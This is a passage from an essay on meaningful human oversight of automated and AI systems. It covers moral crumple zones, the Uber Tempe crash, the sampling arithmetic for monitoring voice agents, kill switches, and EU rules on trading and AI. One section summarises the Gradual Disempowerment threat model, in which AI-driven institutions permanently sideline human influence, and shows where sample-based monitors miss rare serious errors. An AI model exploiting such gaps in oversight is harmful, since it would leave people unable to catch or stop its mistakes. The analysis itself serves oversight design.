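In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the person who stays faces a further danger, because the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the moral and legal blame when it fails. This protects the system and those who built it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude lost control.

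A later case closely, though not perfectly, fits Bainbridge's view that people are bad at monitoring automated systems. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but had not worked out that she was a pedestrian in the car's path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and some months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The woman in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She shared the blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had left her to monitor the car alone.

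The pharmacist is the best example for those who want a named person to answer for each decision. Her liability gives her a reason to refuse and a justification to give her manager, and it works because she can stop the sale. By contrast, the claims doctor who signs 480 refusals in an eight-hour day is answerable for files she had no time to open. Legislators have paid more attention to staff who intervene than to staff who fail to. The Platform Work Directive protects reviewers who override the software, but that protection does not clearly extend to a reviewer whom the platform blames for missing an error she had ten seconds to notice.

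### Institutions that no longer need the work

The claims doctor's position would matter to people beyond her patients if the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) is right. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a firm needs workers who might strike or leave. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI does more of this work, institutions lose that second reason to serve people's interests. This could happen without any hostile AI, if each firm and ministry simply followed its own incentives. Companies that need few workers may then use their wealth to shape the laws that were supposed to restrain them. The process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

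*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a steady loss of human power. Countries that depend on oil revenue need less from their taxpayers, so they offer a rough historical test of whether people lose power when the state relies on them less. The political scientist Michael Ross found that these countries tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found that oil did not make them less democratic.

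A job that exists only because of a rule can still give its holder power. If the health professionals who review claims for a California insurer all declined to sign denials on medical grounds, the insurer would have to stop issuing them, however good its software was. Railroad firemen could likewise threaten to halt the country's trains even though government panels called them unnecessary, but Congress took that power away in a few weeks in the summer of 1963. A rule can make workers indispensable only while legislators want it to, and Kulveit and colleagues expect legislators to want this less as the economy relies less on workers.

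Even without that power, a nominal post has some value, because it pays a wage and gives customers someone to appeal to, occasionally with success. But a firm can pay people without having them sign off on decisions they do not really make. The arbitrators of 1963 gave long-serving firemen lifetime job security without claiming that the engines needed them. An insurer could likewise pay displaced reviewers, or move them to appeals, where they would have fewer but less clear-cut cases.

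A better reason to keep people is that they allow a firm to stop using an AI system that works badly. An electricity supplier that has kept 50 experienced call handlers can withdraw a voice agent that turns out to mistreat customers. A supplier that kept none must first recruit and train replacements, and will be tempted to tolerate the mistreatment in the meantime. This argument depends on the fourth test, because 50 people who have only ever clicked "confirm" would be poorly prepared to take over the calls.

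### Agents that act too fast to check

Software agents carry out a series of actions on their own, and firms cannot realistically employ enough people to review each case. If the supplier's voice agent makes 20,000 changes to customers' accounts a day and a person needs two minutes to check each, the supplier needs more than 80 full-time reviewers. Bainbridge anticipated this problem, writing that when a computer decides faster than an operator can follow, the operator can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions are acceptable.

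In practice, real authority over an AI agent means setting limits, checking samples and being able to stop the agent. One person can check 200 random changes in just under seven hours. If the agent gets 1% of changes wrong, she will find about two errors a day and will soon notice if that becomes ten. But if the agent makes 20,000 changes a day and one in 10,000 wrongly cuts off a customer's electricity, that happens twice a day. Her sample will catch one only about once in 50 days, after some 100 households have lost their supply. Sampling therefore works for common errors, but rare, serious ones need a limit, such as a rule that the agent can never disconnect anybody.

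Whether a manager can realistically stop the agent depends on how many staff are left to do its work by hand. A fault that goes unnoticed for an hour affects more than 800 accounts. If each change takes five minutes by hand, 50 handlers can make 4,800 a day, about a quarter of the agent's work. A manager who knows that stopping the agent will leave three-quarters of customers without service will hesitate to do it, whatever authority she has on paper.

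The four tests still apply, but to different people. Whoever sets the refund limit may have real control over thousands of decisions, while the handlers who check samples have very little, especially if they can correct an account but not the instruction that caused the error. An oversight rule of this kind could provide fully meaningful oversight while preserving only three jobs.

EU financial rules already control algorithmic trading without requiring a person to approve each order. The risk was clear on 1 August 2012, when faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Since 2018 the EU has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to cap the price and size of orders before they go out, to have a "kill functionality" that cancels all outstanding orders at once, to monitor trading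 with alerts that arrive within five seconds, and to review their systems every year. These are deployment rules because they bind the firm that trades, whoever wrote the algorithm.

General AI rules only partly address whether human overseers have real authority. Under the AI Act, the overseers of a high-risk system must be able to stop it but do not have to check every case. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. This is the closest the Act comes to a crew-size rule. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. But a voice agent that handles refunds is probably not high-risk, and its human overseers are not platform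 workers, so neither law would require the supplier to set limits for it.

The AI Act also does not require anyone to test whether overseers can still do the work unaided, or require deployers to keep enough of them to manage if the AI system is stopped. Aviation regulators are stricter about practice. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days before flying passengers. An equivalent rule for the claims doctor would require her to read a set number of files in full each quarter and decide them before seeing the software's answer.
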